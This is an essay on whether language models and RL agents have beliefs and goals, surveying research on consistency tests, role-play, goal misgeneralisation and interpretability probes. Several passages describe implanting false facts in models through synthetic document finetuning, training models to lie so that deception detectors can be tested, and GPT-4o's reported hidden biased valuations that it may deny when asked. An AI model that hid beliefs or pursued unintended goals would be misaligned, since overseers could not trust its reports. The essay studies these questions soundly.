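If a language model puts the probability at 0.3 but then advises against the precaution, its *stated* belief is 0.3, while its advice suggests a *revealed* belief below 0.2. But the model may have misread the costs, or it may not be minimising expected loss. People give mismatched answers too, so we can learn little from a single mismatch.

Some people object to calling the probabilities a model reports "beliefs". In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical post on a statistics blog, Jessica imagined a speaker who means only those probabilities by the word. Her audience rejects "beliefs", then "subjective distributions", then "representations", until her time runs out. The speaker points out that people's reported beliefs depend on how one asks, and often fail to explain their decisions. Her point is fair, but it leaves open whether a model's reported probabilities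 explain what the model does.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models act on the beliefs they express by treating belief as a hidden quantity that every answer measures imperfectly. Imprecise thermometers in a room may disagree, but their readings should all rise as it warms. Likewise, if a model believes to some degree that a patient is ill, a single number for that degree of belief should account for most of what the model says about the patient, however it is asked.

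The study used three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each. In one, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

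For every case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions. Three asked how likely the unknown was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no threshold, and the other 12 expressed four thresholds in three ways each. To set a threshold of 20%, they could tell the model to screen if the probability was at least 20%, tell it that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offer a bet that won 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 otherwise. The $1 precaution works the same way, since it leaves you $4 better off if you needed it and $1 worse off if you didn't. In general, a ratio of r to 1 between these two amounts gives a threshold of 1/(r + 1).

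Let z be the hidden degree of belief, between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no question, Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probability P of a "yes" follows

log[P/(1 − P)] = α + β · log[z/(1 − z)]

where β is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated α and β for each question from one set of cases. With α = 2.77 and β = 2, the model would say yes half the time at z = 0.2, about 88% of the time at z = 0.4 and about 16% of the time at z = 0.1. A larger β makes the switch from no to yes sharper. The restriction to rising curves is important, because with complicated enough rules a single number could encode any behaviour whatever, and then finding one would show nothing.

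On new cases, they estimated z from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. One measure was how often the predictions put a pair of cases in the right order, for instance by ranking a patient the model would screen above one it would not. For the highly capable models among the nine tested, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for less capable models were much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the predictions.

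Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, predicting kinds of answers they hadn't used to fit their equations. They fitted the equations on two of the three ways of setting a threshold and predicted answers for the third, or fitted them on two subjects and predicted answers about the other. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even when both the wording and the subject were new. This is better evidence than the original result, because an observer who knows what someone believes should be able to predict choices she hasn't seen that person make.

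The strongest models also came close to the thresholds in their instructions. Weaker ones shifted with the wording, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder still think that many weaker models have degrees of belief, because their answers rise and fall together. On this view, such a model is like a thermometer with the wrong numbers painted on it. For the best models, the stated probability alone was over 90% as predictive as all the other answers combined. Asking such a model for a probability is therefore a good way to measure whatever guides its decisions.

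Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. A hospital's risk calculator, which adds up points for age and blood pressure and compares the total with a cut-off, would pass the kidney test perfectly. The best reply is that the calculator works only on kidneys, whereas the same language model can also handle werewolves and survey experiments. Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions about questions with two possible answers, and they don't claim that models form beliefs in the way people do.

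Their results also provide little evidence about dormant beliefs. The patient was new to the model, and it was prompted to reason in writing before it answered. It formed an opinion 16 separate times, and the opinions agreed. In Audi's terms, this agreement reflects a stable disposition to believe that the patient is ill, not a belief the model already held.

### Facts that training puts in

A fact stored in a model's weights during training is more like the sleeping woman's knowledge of Lima. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, and measured how deeply the models believed them.

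They compared three methods. The simplest was to state the fact in the instructions that precede a conversation. Another model wrote 20 versions of these instructions, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second method was to edit selected weights directly, as in the experiment that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but with a newer technique. The third was *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model wrote tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers that took the false fact for granted, and the researchers trained the target model on these mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also put a marker at the start of each invented document. Without the marker and the ordinary pages, the trained model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

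Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, and 24 claims of varying plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing it had learned contradicted them. Others concerned earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a new league in 2022. The rest included technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and egregious ones, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

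Slocum and colleagues counted a belief as deep if it had three features:

- *Generality.* The model should use the fact where it is relevant but nobody has mentioned it. They asked for the code for a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery and for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- *Robustness.* The belief should survive challenge. They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns.
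- *Internal similarity.* The model's activations for the false claim should resemble those for things it learned in the usual way.

Direct editing performed poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others. Instructions got the model to apply a claim in new contexts, such as writing oven code for 450°F, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. Training on invented documents produced beliefs that carried over to new contexts and held up when challenged, except for the more egregious facts. Trained models also produced counterarguments that cited details from the documents. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In a separate test on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of critical thinking did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs.

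The contrast between instructions and training supports treating a fact in the weights differently from one that appears only in a conversation. Measuring *generality* alone would not have revealed this difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an intermediate method, which trains a model on documents that are each preceded by a statement of the fact the document assumes, so that the model learns to take such statements as true. A fact introduced this way has more effect than one in ordinary instructions, but the model still gives it up under repeated push-back, unlike facts it learned through document training.

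For the internal tests, Slocum and colleagues first used an ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge. It mostly classified the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, even when the claims came from instructions rather than training. A model can therefore encode a claim as true during a conversation and abandon it a few turns later, so the probe may have been detecting what was true according to the conversation.

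They then tried to build a probe that would detect the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing, and tested whether a probe trained on 59 of the 60 subjects could tell truth from falsehood on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the falsehoods, whichever method had implanted them. It missed only plausible falsehoods implanted by document training: all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

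A probe that can pick out an implanted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe used features that responded to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text was. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have detected traces of their style. Similarly, if a woman learned a fact about Lima from an excitable teacher, her memory of it might differ from her other geographical knowledge, but she could believe it just as firmly.

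The trained models were not always consistent. One that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the model has stored both the false law and the true one, and that which one it retrieves depends on the question. Schwitzgebel could say that the model is between believing the false law and not believing it.

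### When both the belief and the act are sentences

If a man says a bridge is safe but drives ten miles out of his way to avoid it, we would usually trust the detour more than the remark as evidence of what he believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model which only converses takes no such actions. If it calls the bridge safe in one conversation and dangerous in another, we can't use its actions to judge which it believes.

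Smith and colleagues needed to know what language models believe because they wanted to test methods for detecting when an AI system is deceiving someone. Testing a detector requires examples known to be deceptive, and a statement is deceptive only if the speaker doesn't believe it. They take the intentional stance and treat beliefs, desires and actions as linked, so that knowing two of the three helps us infer the third. We can guess what animals desire, since most want food, safety and mates. But we are unsure what a chatbot desires, and its only actions are speech, so too many combinations of belief and desire fit what it says.

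When a model accepted a bet in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, it only wrote "Accept the bet", and it won and lost nothing. The points in the prompt worked more like an instruction about which threshold to apply than like a stake. The experiment therefore shows that capable models apply thresholds consistently to their estimates, but not that they would risk anything on those estimates.

Still, acting on a belief doesn't require physical movement. A person can place a bet by saying "I'll take it", and we count that as an action because she will have to pay if she loses. For a sentence to be good evidence of a model's belief, something the model is trying to achieve should depend on whether the belief is true. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that write software or use other tools. If a coding agent tells its user that the settings are in one folder but repeatedly opens another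 folder and successfully changes them there, the folder it opens is better evidence of where it takes the settings to be. Slocum and colleagues' oven code is a step in this direction, although nobody used the code to bake anything.

Training a belief into a model doesn't remove the difficulty of finding out what it believes. Smith and colleagues had hoped to get examples that were definitely lies by implanting a known belief and then training the model to lie about it. But researchers can only check whether the implanting worked by using the same methods they would use for any other belief. If the model has also learned to hide the belief, they can't rely on asking it, and must look for effects on behaviour that it hasn't learned to conceal.

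### Role-play

A model might act consistently on the beliefs it expresses without holding them itself. An actor playing Hamlet consistently speaks and behaves like someone who believes that his uncle is a murderer. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot's apparent beliefs likewise belong to a character it plays. A model playing a knowledgeable assistant will answer "Lima" when asked for the capital of Peru because such an assistant would say that.

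Shanahan and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison with an actor is imperfect. An actor has studied one part and still has his own opinions when the play is over. In their account, the network is a *simulator* that can produce any number of characters. At any point in a conversation, many characters fit what has been said so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They denied that the simulator has beliefs or aims of its own.

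Their best argument used the game of twenty questions. Suppose a chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers yes-or-no questions and, when the player gives up, says it was a teapot. If the player makes the program generate that last answer again, it may say a lantern, which fits the earlier answers equally well. Someone who had thought of a teapot at the start would say "teapot" every time. The chatbot's answers are consistent, but they aren't based on a belief about a chosen object. They noted that a program could avoid this by writing the object down where the player can't see it, which models that reason privately before answering can now do.

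The same test gives a different result for settled facts. A good model will say "Lima" every time we repeat the question. Shanahan and colleagues accepted that such facts are encoded in the weights. Their example was a model that says France are the world champions because it was trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Its answers would vary less than those of a model making something up. They described the model as playing an honest person from 2018 who believes France are the champions. But if every honest character the network produces would name France, the belief depends more on the network than on any one character, and it is less clear why we should credit it only to the characters.

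Shanahan and colleagues also restricted their argument to *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, and said that further training might blur the line between simulator and character. Today's chatbots have all had extensive further training, much of it meant to give them one steady character. Applying the role-play view to them therefore requires new evidence, though their training doesn't refute it. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) defended a related account, which explains our conversations with chatbots as make-believe. This may explain how we manage to talk with a chatbot, but it doesn't explain why an oven temperature implanted in the chatbot appears in the code it writes.

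### Which thing has the beliefs?

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks what has the quasi-beliefs that DeVita found hollow. Quasi-beliefs need not be genuine beliefs, so he can say that the thing we talk to has them without deciding whether it is merely playing a part.

Chalmers argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a *thread*, a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the previous step. As Congdon (2025) recounts the argument in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers rules out the model because its weights are only numbers that do nothing by themselves, and because a company can replace the model halfway through a conversation while the user still seems to be talking to the same partner. He rules out the computer because computers serve many users at once, and a conversation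 may move between machines without anybody noticing.

A thread can be dormant much as a sleeper is. If a user tells a chatbot that her flight to Lima leaves from gate 12 and then goes to bed, there may be no computer working on their conversation until morning, when a different machine could continue it. Overnight, the thread's quasi-belief about the gate is in the saved text, ready for use. Otto's notebook is similar, except that Otto has to remember to look in it, whereas the program passes the whole text to the network at every step.

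Congdon objects that a single instruction to play a villain will reverse many of a chatbot's quasi-beliefs, and he thinks something so easily reversed is a prediction about the context rather than a psychological state. He also suggests that two models could take turns producing the tokens of one reply, and that the reply would probably still make sense, though he hasn't tried it. He infers that a thread may have no more unity than its individual tokens. One reply to the villain objection is that a new character with new beliefs has taken over. Simon, a commenter on the newsletter pauldfr, suspects that people talk of role-play because they are looking for a single set of beliefs for the whole model, when each conversation has its own agent.

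Experiments by Smolin and Wilder suggest that a model's opinion of a patient comes partly from its weights and partly from the conversation. They had two models reason in writing about a case five separate times, without committing to a number, and then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. They could predict a model's decisions with some success from probabilities it had given after different reasoning about the same case, but they usually did better with probabilities that followed the same reasoning.

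So there may be no single answer to who or what holds the beliefs a language model expresses. The belief about the gate number belongs to the conversation, and would be lost if someone deleted the text. The belief that Lima is the capital of Peru belongs to the weights. If a company swapped in a model trained to believe that the capital is Cusco, the answers in the same conversation would change even though no one had argued for Cusco.

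### Telling a character's belief from the network's

If a belief belongs only to a character, it should disappear when the model stops playing that character. Smith and colleagues tested this with MASK, a set of tests meant to measure whether models are honest. In one test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and the president asks about a possible breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well, but it also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini after prompts like this that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

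They got another result when the instructions told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise, although strong evidence could do it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so obedience doesn't seem to explain the result. They concluded that the instructions had probably changed what the model believed about itself. Instructions had a weak effect in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, which may be because a model that has read thousands of recipes has far more reason to doubt a strange oven temperature than to doubt what it is told about who made it.

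The implanted facts pass a similar test. When Slocum and colleagues told the trained models to ignore what they had been taught and say what they actually believed, most of the false beliefs barely weakened. Someone who thinks the models are role-playing can object that they were still playing an assistant from a world where cakes bake at 450°F. Smith and colleagues agree that worries about role-play apply to trained beliefs too. Researchers could address this objection by having the trained model play characters that the invented documents never described, such as a ship's cook in 1900 or a chemist who has never baked, and checking whether the false temperature still affects what each character does.

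A test with real tools would be more revealing. Suppose a model that can book travel plays a stubborn geographer who insists that Cusco is the capital of Peru. The user then asks it to book a real flight for a colleague who has an appointment at a Peruvian ministry. If it books a flight to Lima while the geographer still talks about Cusco, the model is acting on the fact that Lima is the capital, and the character's belief can't explain the booking. If it books a flight to Cusco, the character's belief is guiding the model's actions, at least for that conversation. Researchers could also apply a truth probe while the geographer was speaking, then change the activations it identified to see whether the booking changed.

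A defender of the role-play objection could say that the sensible travel agent is just another character. Shanahan and colleagues wrote that with chatbots it is "role-play all the way down". But if every possible result counts as role-play, the objection no longer predicts anything about what models will do. It can still be a reason not to use the word "belief", but only if it rests on a theory of what belief requires, such as consciousness or a life outside language, rather than on how the model behaves.

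## What would justify saying that a trained network has goals?

A woman who believes that the ministry is in Lima will fly there only if she also wants to visit it. On the interpretationist view that Goldstein and Levinstein described, a network without goals would have no beliefs either. Goals can also be dormant, since the woman still wants to visit the ministry while she is asleep. People use "goal" to mean several things when they talk about networks.

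The *training objective* is the quantity that training adjusts the weights to improve. For a language model learning to predict text, this is the loss, which training lowers. In reinforcement learning, it is the numerical reward that a program receives for some of the actions it tries, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A system has a *behavioural tendency* if it keeps bringing about the same outcome in varied circumstances. A *represented goal* is an inner state that represents an outcome and guides the system's actions towards it.

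Water tends to reach the bottom of a hill without representing that as a goal. People do represent goals, but not always the ones evolution selected for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that evolution optimised our ancestors for genetic fitness, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. A network may likewise pursue something other than its training objective.

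### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game that generates its own levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

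An observer who had seen only the training levels could not have chosen between "it wants the coin" and "it goes right", since both fitted every successful run. Moving the coin separates these two explanations, but the agent might instead have been heading for a tall wall. Further experiments favoured going right over heading for the wall. They also showed that the question "what is its goal?" had different answers for two parts of this small network. The *actor*, which chooses the moves, had learned to move in a particular direction, while the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is coming, had learned to associate reward with a place.

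An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

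The agents generalised much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere. The reward was the same in all these cases, so nobody could have worked out the agents' goals from the reward alone.

Varied training can rule out only the alternatives that somebody has thought of. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training fitted the goal of reaching lines and the goal of reaching yellow things equally well, so whether it had learned the right goal depends on which one the designers intended.

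### Bad planning as an alternative explanation

Moving the coin shows what the agent wants only if we assume that an agent that wants the coin and can see it will go and get it. Without that assumption, the CoinRun agent could still want the coin but be a bad planner that always heads for where coins used to be.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this point. They described an agent as a reward function R, which says how much it wants each action in each situation, together with a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation:

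p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects them, if only one that ignores R and always outputs π. The proof takes a line, but it means that behaviour alone places no limit on what an agent might want. Three explanations are always available:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the behaviour anyway.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does in each situation, and plans perfectly.
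- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose the right one. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could output it. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three odd explanations consists of the policy plus a few instructions, so it is close to the minimum length. A sensible account of someone's preferences and weaknesses contains more information and will probably be longer. Reversing an explanation also adds almost no length. If an account on which the woman wants to reach Lima fits what she does, so does one on which she wants to avoid Lima but plans as if she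 wanted the opposite. These conclusions depend on which programming language we use to measure length, and there is no agreed test of which languages are reasonable.

More observation doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem applies even to an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation. The observer needs an assumption about how the agent plans or what it is likely to want. Dennett's intentional stance supplies both, but it is much harder to say what a network ought to want than what a person ought to. Assuming that a network wants whatever earned it rewards in training gives the wrong answer for the CoinRun agent.

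Looking inside the network might help, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. The planner and the reward function in the theorem are only factors into which an observer divides the behaviour. But if a network had one component that marked outcomes as worth reaching and another that searched for ways to reach them, a researcher could compare a proposed explanation with those components.

### Scoring a mouse's interest in cheese

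In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it chooses at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end equally often. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. We give getting the cheese a utility of +1 and missing it a utility of −1. We then need to say how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave, without assuming that it never makes mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues considered every level of success a cheese-seeker could have, and for each level took the policy that was otherwise as random as possible. This avoids building in any assumption beyond the goal. On these policies, the probability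 of going towards the cheese is

q = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. With β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows, q approaches 1. The value that best predicts this mouse is β = log 2, or about 0.69, which makes q equal to 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. If we had supposed that it chose at random, the average would be log ½ = −0.69. MEG is the difference:

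MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0. We can read the score as a weight of evidence. Eight trips to the cheese out of ten would be about seven times as likely if the mouse were seeking the cheese as if it were choosing at random.

We can apply the same measure to a miniature version of CoinRun, in which the agent makes one choice between left and right and always goes right:

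| Where the coin is | Score for "get the coin" | Score for "end up on the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Left or right equally often | 0 | 0.69 |

When the coin is always on the right, wanting the coin and wanting to go right get the same score. When the coin can be on either side, going right collects it half the time, which is no better than chance, so the score for wanting the coin drops to zero.

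A machine whose "right" button had jammed would get the same scores as this agent, though nobody would say it had a goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the highest possible score if we count its own actions as its goal. They therefore measure goal-directedness towards other things, such as where the agent ends up. This works better in the full game, where the agent needs different jumps on each level to reach the right-hand end. It works badly for a chatbot, and they say measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

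A low score may only mean that the researcher failed to think of the right outcome. Two almost identical agents can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. Scores are also lower for easy goals than for hard ones. In a small grid with a cliff along one side, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, and an agent that was perfect at reaching the target scored lower. This makes sense if the score measures evidence, because reaching a large target by accident is easier. But a thirsty man doesn't want water less when standing next to a tap, so the score would be an odd measure of how much an agent wants something.

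The measure also can't distinguish ends from means. Suppose the mouse can affect whether it gets cheese only by pressing a lever. MacDermott and colleagues proved that in cases like this the mouse will score at least as high for some goal concerning the lever as for any goal concerning the cheese. To find out which goal the mouse was pursuing, we would have to disconnect the lever from the cheese or study the mouse's brain. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that studying a network's inner workings might reveal which outcomes it pursues and whether it would pursue them in new situations, although in 2024 they thought the methods were at an early stage.

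### A signal that follows the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had already tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a network trained by Langosco and colleagues. In training, the network had learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in a five-by-five region in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

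Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. Using only three distances, they predicted which way the network would go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network seemed more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer to that square in a straight line, even after they accounted for the number of steps through the maze. They concluded that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

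About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. The researchers raised just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of those 11 grids, at a position where there was no cheese. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They couldn't send it to every part of the maze this way, and editing all 11 grids worked only slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

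They also copied the 11 grids from one maze into another, to check that the grids affected behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese. Copying them changed the network's preferred move where the routes parted in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

Mini and colleagues call these grids goal representations, but the experiment also fits the view that they represent where the cheese is. If we tricked a real mouse about where its cheese was, it would go to the wrong place because we had changed its belief, not its goal. The network approaches the marked place, instead of avoiding it, because of how its later layers use the grids. A functionalist could say that this use is all there is to wanting the cheese. Someone who thinks that a goal must represent an outcome *as something to bring about*, the kind of attitude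 that Chalmers wanted to log, would ask for an experiment that makes the network pursue some other object while its grids still mark the cheese correctly.

When the network heads for the corner, its goal of reaching the cheese could be dormant, like the woman's wish to visit the ministry while she is thinking about breakfast. It could also be active but outweighed, like a dieter's wish for cake. To tell which, researchers could blank out the cheese grids in mazes where the network goes to the corner. If this made the network even more likely to choose the corner, the goal had been active but outweighed.

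### Plans in a box-pushing game

A plan is better evidence of a represented goal than a marker for the cheese's position, because a plan includes the steps that lead to an outcome. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so thinking ahead helps. The agent's designers had not given it an explicit model of the game for trying out moves in advance.

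Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would represent, for each square, the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They trained simple probes to read these directions from the agent's activations. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. The decoded directions, drawn as arrows, usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box, and others backwards from a target. In some examples the agent appeared to drop a blocked route and find a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

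To alter the plans, they then built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. Using the directions that the probes had learned, they edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to make a square at the start of the long route point along it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90% to 99% of attempts, and edits to a box's path in 56% to 81%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded much less often, averaging 28% to 34% for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for a box's path, though these results varied widely.

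The agent still finished the puzzle, so the edits can't simply have confused it. They changed how it got the boxes onto the targets but not whether it did, as we would expect if it was using a plan to reach a fixed outcome. This is stronger evidence of a represented goal than the cheese grids provide. The weakest part is the claim that the agent evaluates its plans, which rests largely on the researchers' interpretation of examples. The goal is also extremely narrow, since the agent, like a chess computer, pursues one aim in one kind of game. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general can learn to plan in environments of any kind.

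### Consistent choices in language models

Language models deal with far more subjects than a Sokoban agent, but a conversation's intended outcome is harder to identify. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 23 models which of two states of the world they preferred, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They drew the pairs from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property.

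If a model prefers x to y and y to z, but also z to x, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of scores can represent them. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average score μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible, using the formula

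P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 69% of the time. The scores predicted new answers better for larger models than for smaller ones.

A lack of cycles in a network's choices is not enough to show that it has goals. A program that always chose whichever description came first in alphabetical order would never produce a cycle, and a set of scores would fit its choices perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues ran other tests that such a program would fail. Larger models mostly valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results. They also tended to value a situation according to what it was likely to lead to, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. When asked open questions, such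 as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time, even though they had many options to choose from.

The answers may be less stable than the scores suggest. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the two outcomes in both orders and combined the results. A model that answers "A" both times has chosen each outcome once, so it looks indifferent between them, even though its choice depended entirely on the order. Larger models gave more consistent answers across such variations, so this problem should affect them less, but it is still a reason to look at the separate answers as well as the fitted scores. Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that small changes in wording alter what models do also applies here.

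From the choices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They take these choices to reveal the model's real values, although they say it may deny such preferences when asked directly. By Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning, that conclusion needs an assumption about how the model gets from its values to its answers. Perhaps it values all lives equally but makes systematic mistakes when it must reply with one letter. The researchers also estimated the rate by fitting curves to many comparisons, rather than from a trade that the model accepted. Its answers had no consequences, so they are open to the same doubt as bets that nobody pays out. They are also open to the objection that they belong to a character the model is playing.

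### Effort towards a given goal

People who want something usually make an effort to get it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured whether models use the abilities they have when someone gives them a task. A model that fails may be doing its best, so they compared its result with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

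In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with a typical error of 10%. Suppose a random pair of blocks makes a tower of 15 cm, the model could reach 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, and it reaches 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over the random pair, so its score is 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested how carefully each model could measure by asking it separately to estimate the height of one block. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and they ranked in much the same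 order from task to task. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well be more thorough.

A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A student who hurries through her homework to get to a party is strongly pursuing a goal, though not the one her teacher set. The measure shows how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so it can't detect goals outside them.

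In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model's behaviour depended on the task and not on incidental features of the layout, such as the goal being on the right.

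The model also behaved as if it had an aim that nobody had given it. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. In an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a game agent that earned rewards only for opening chests kept collecting keys even when it had more than it could use.

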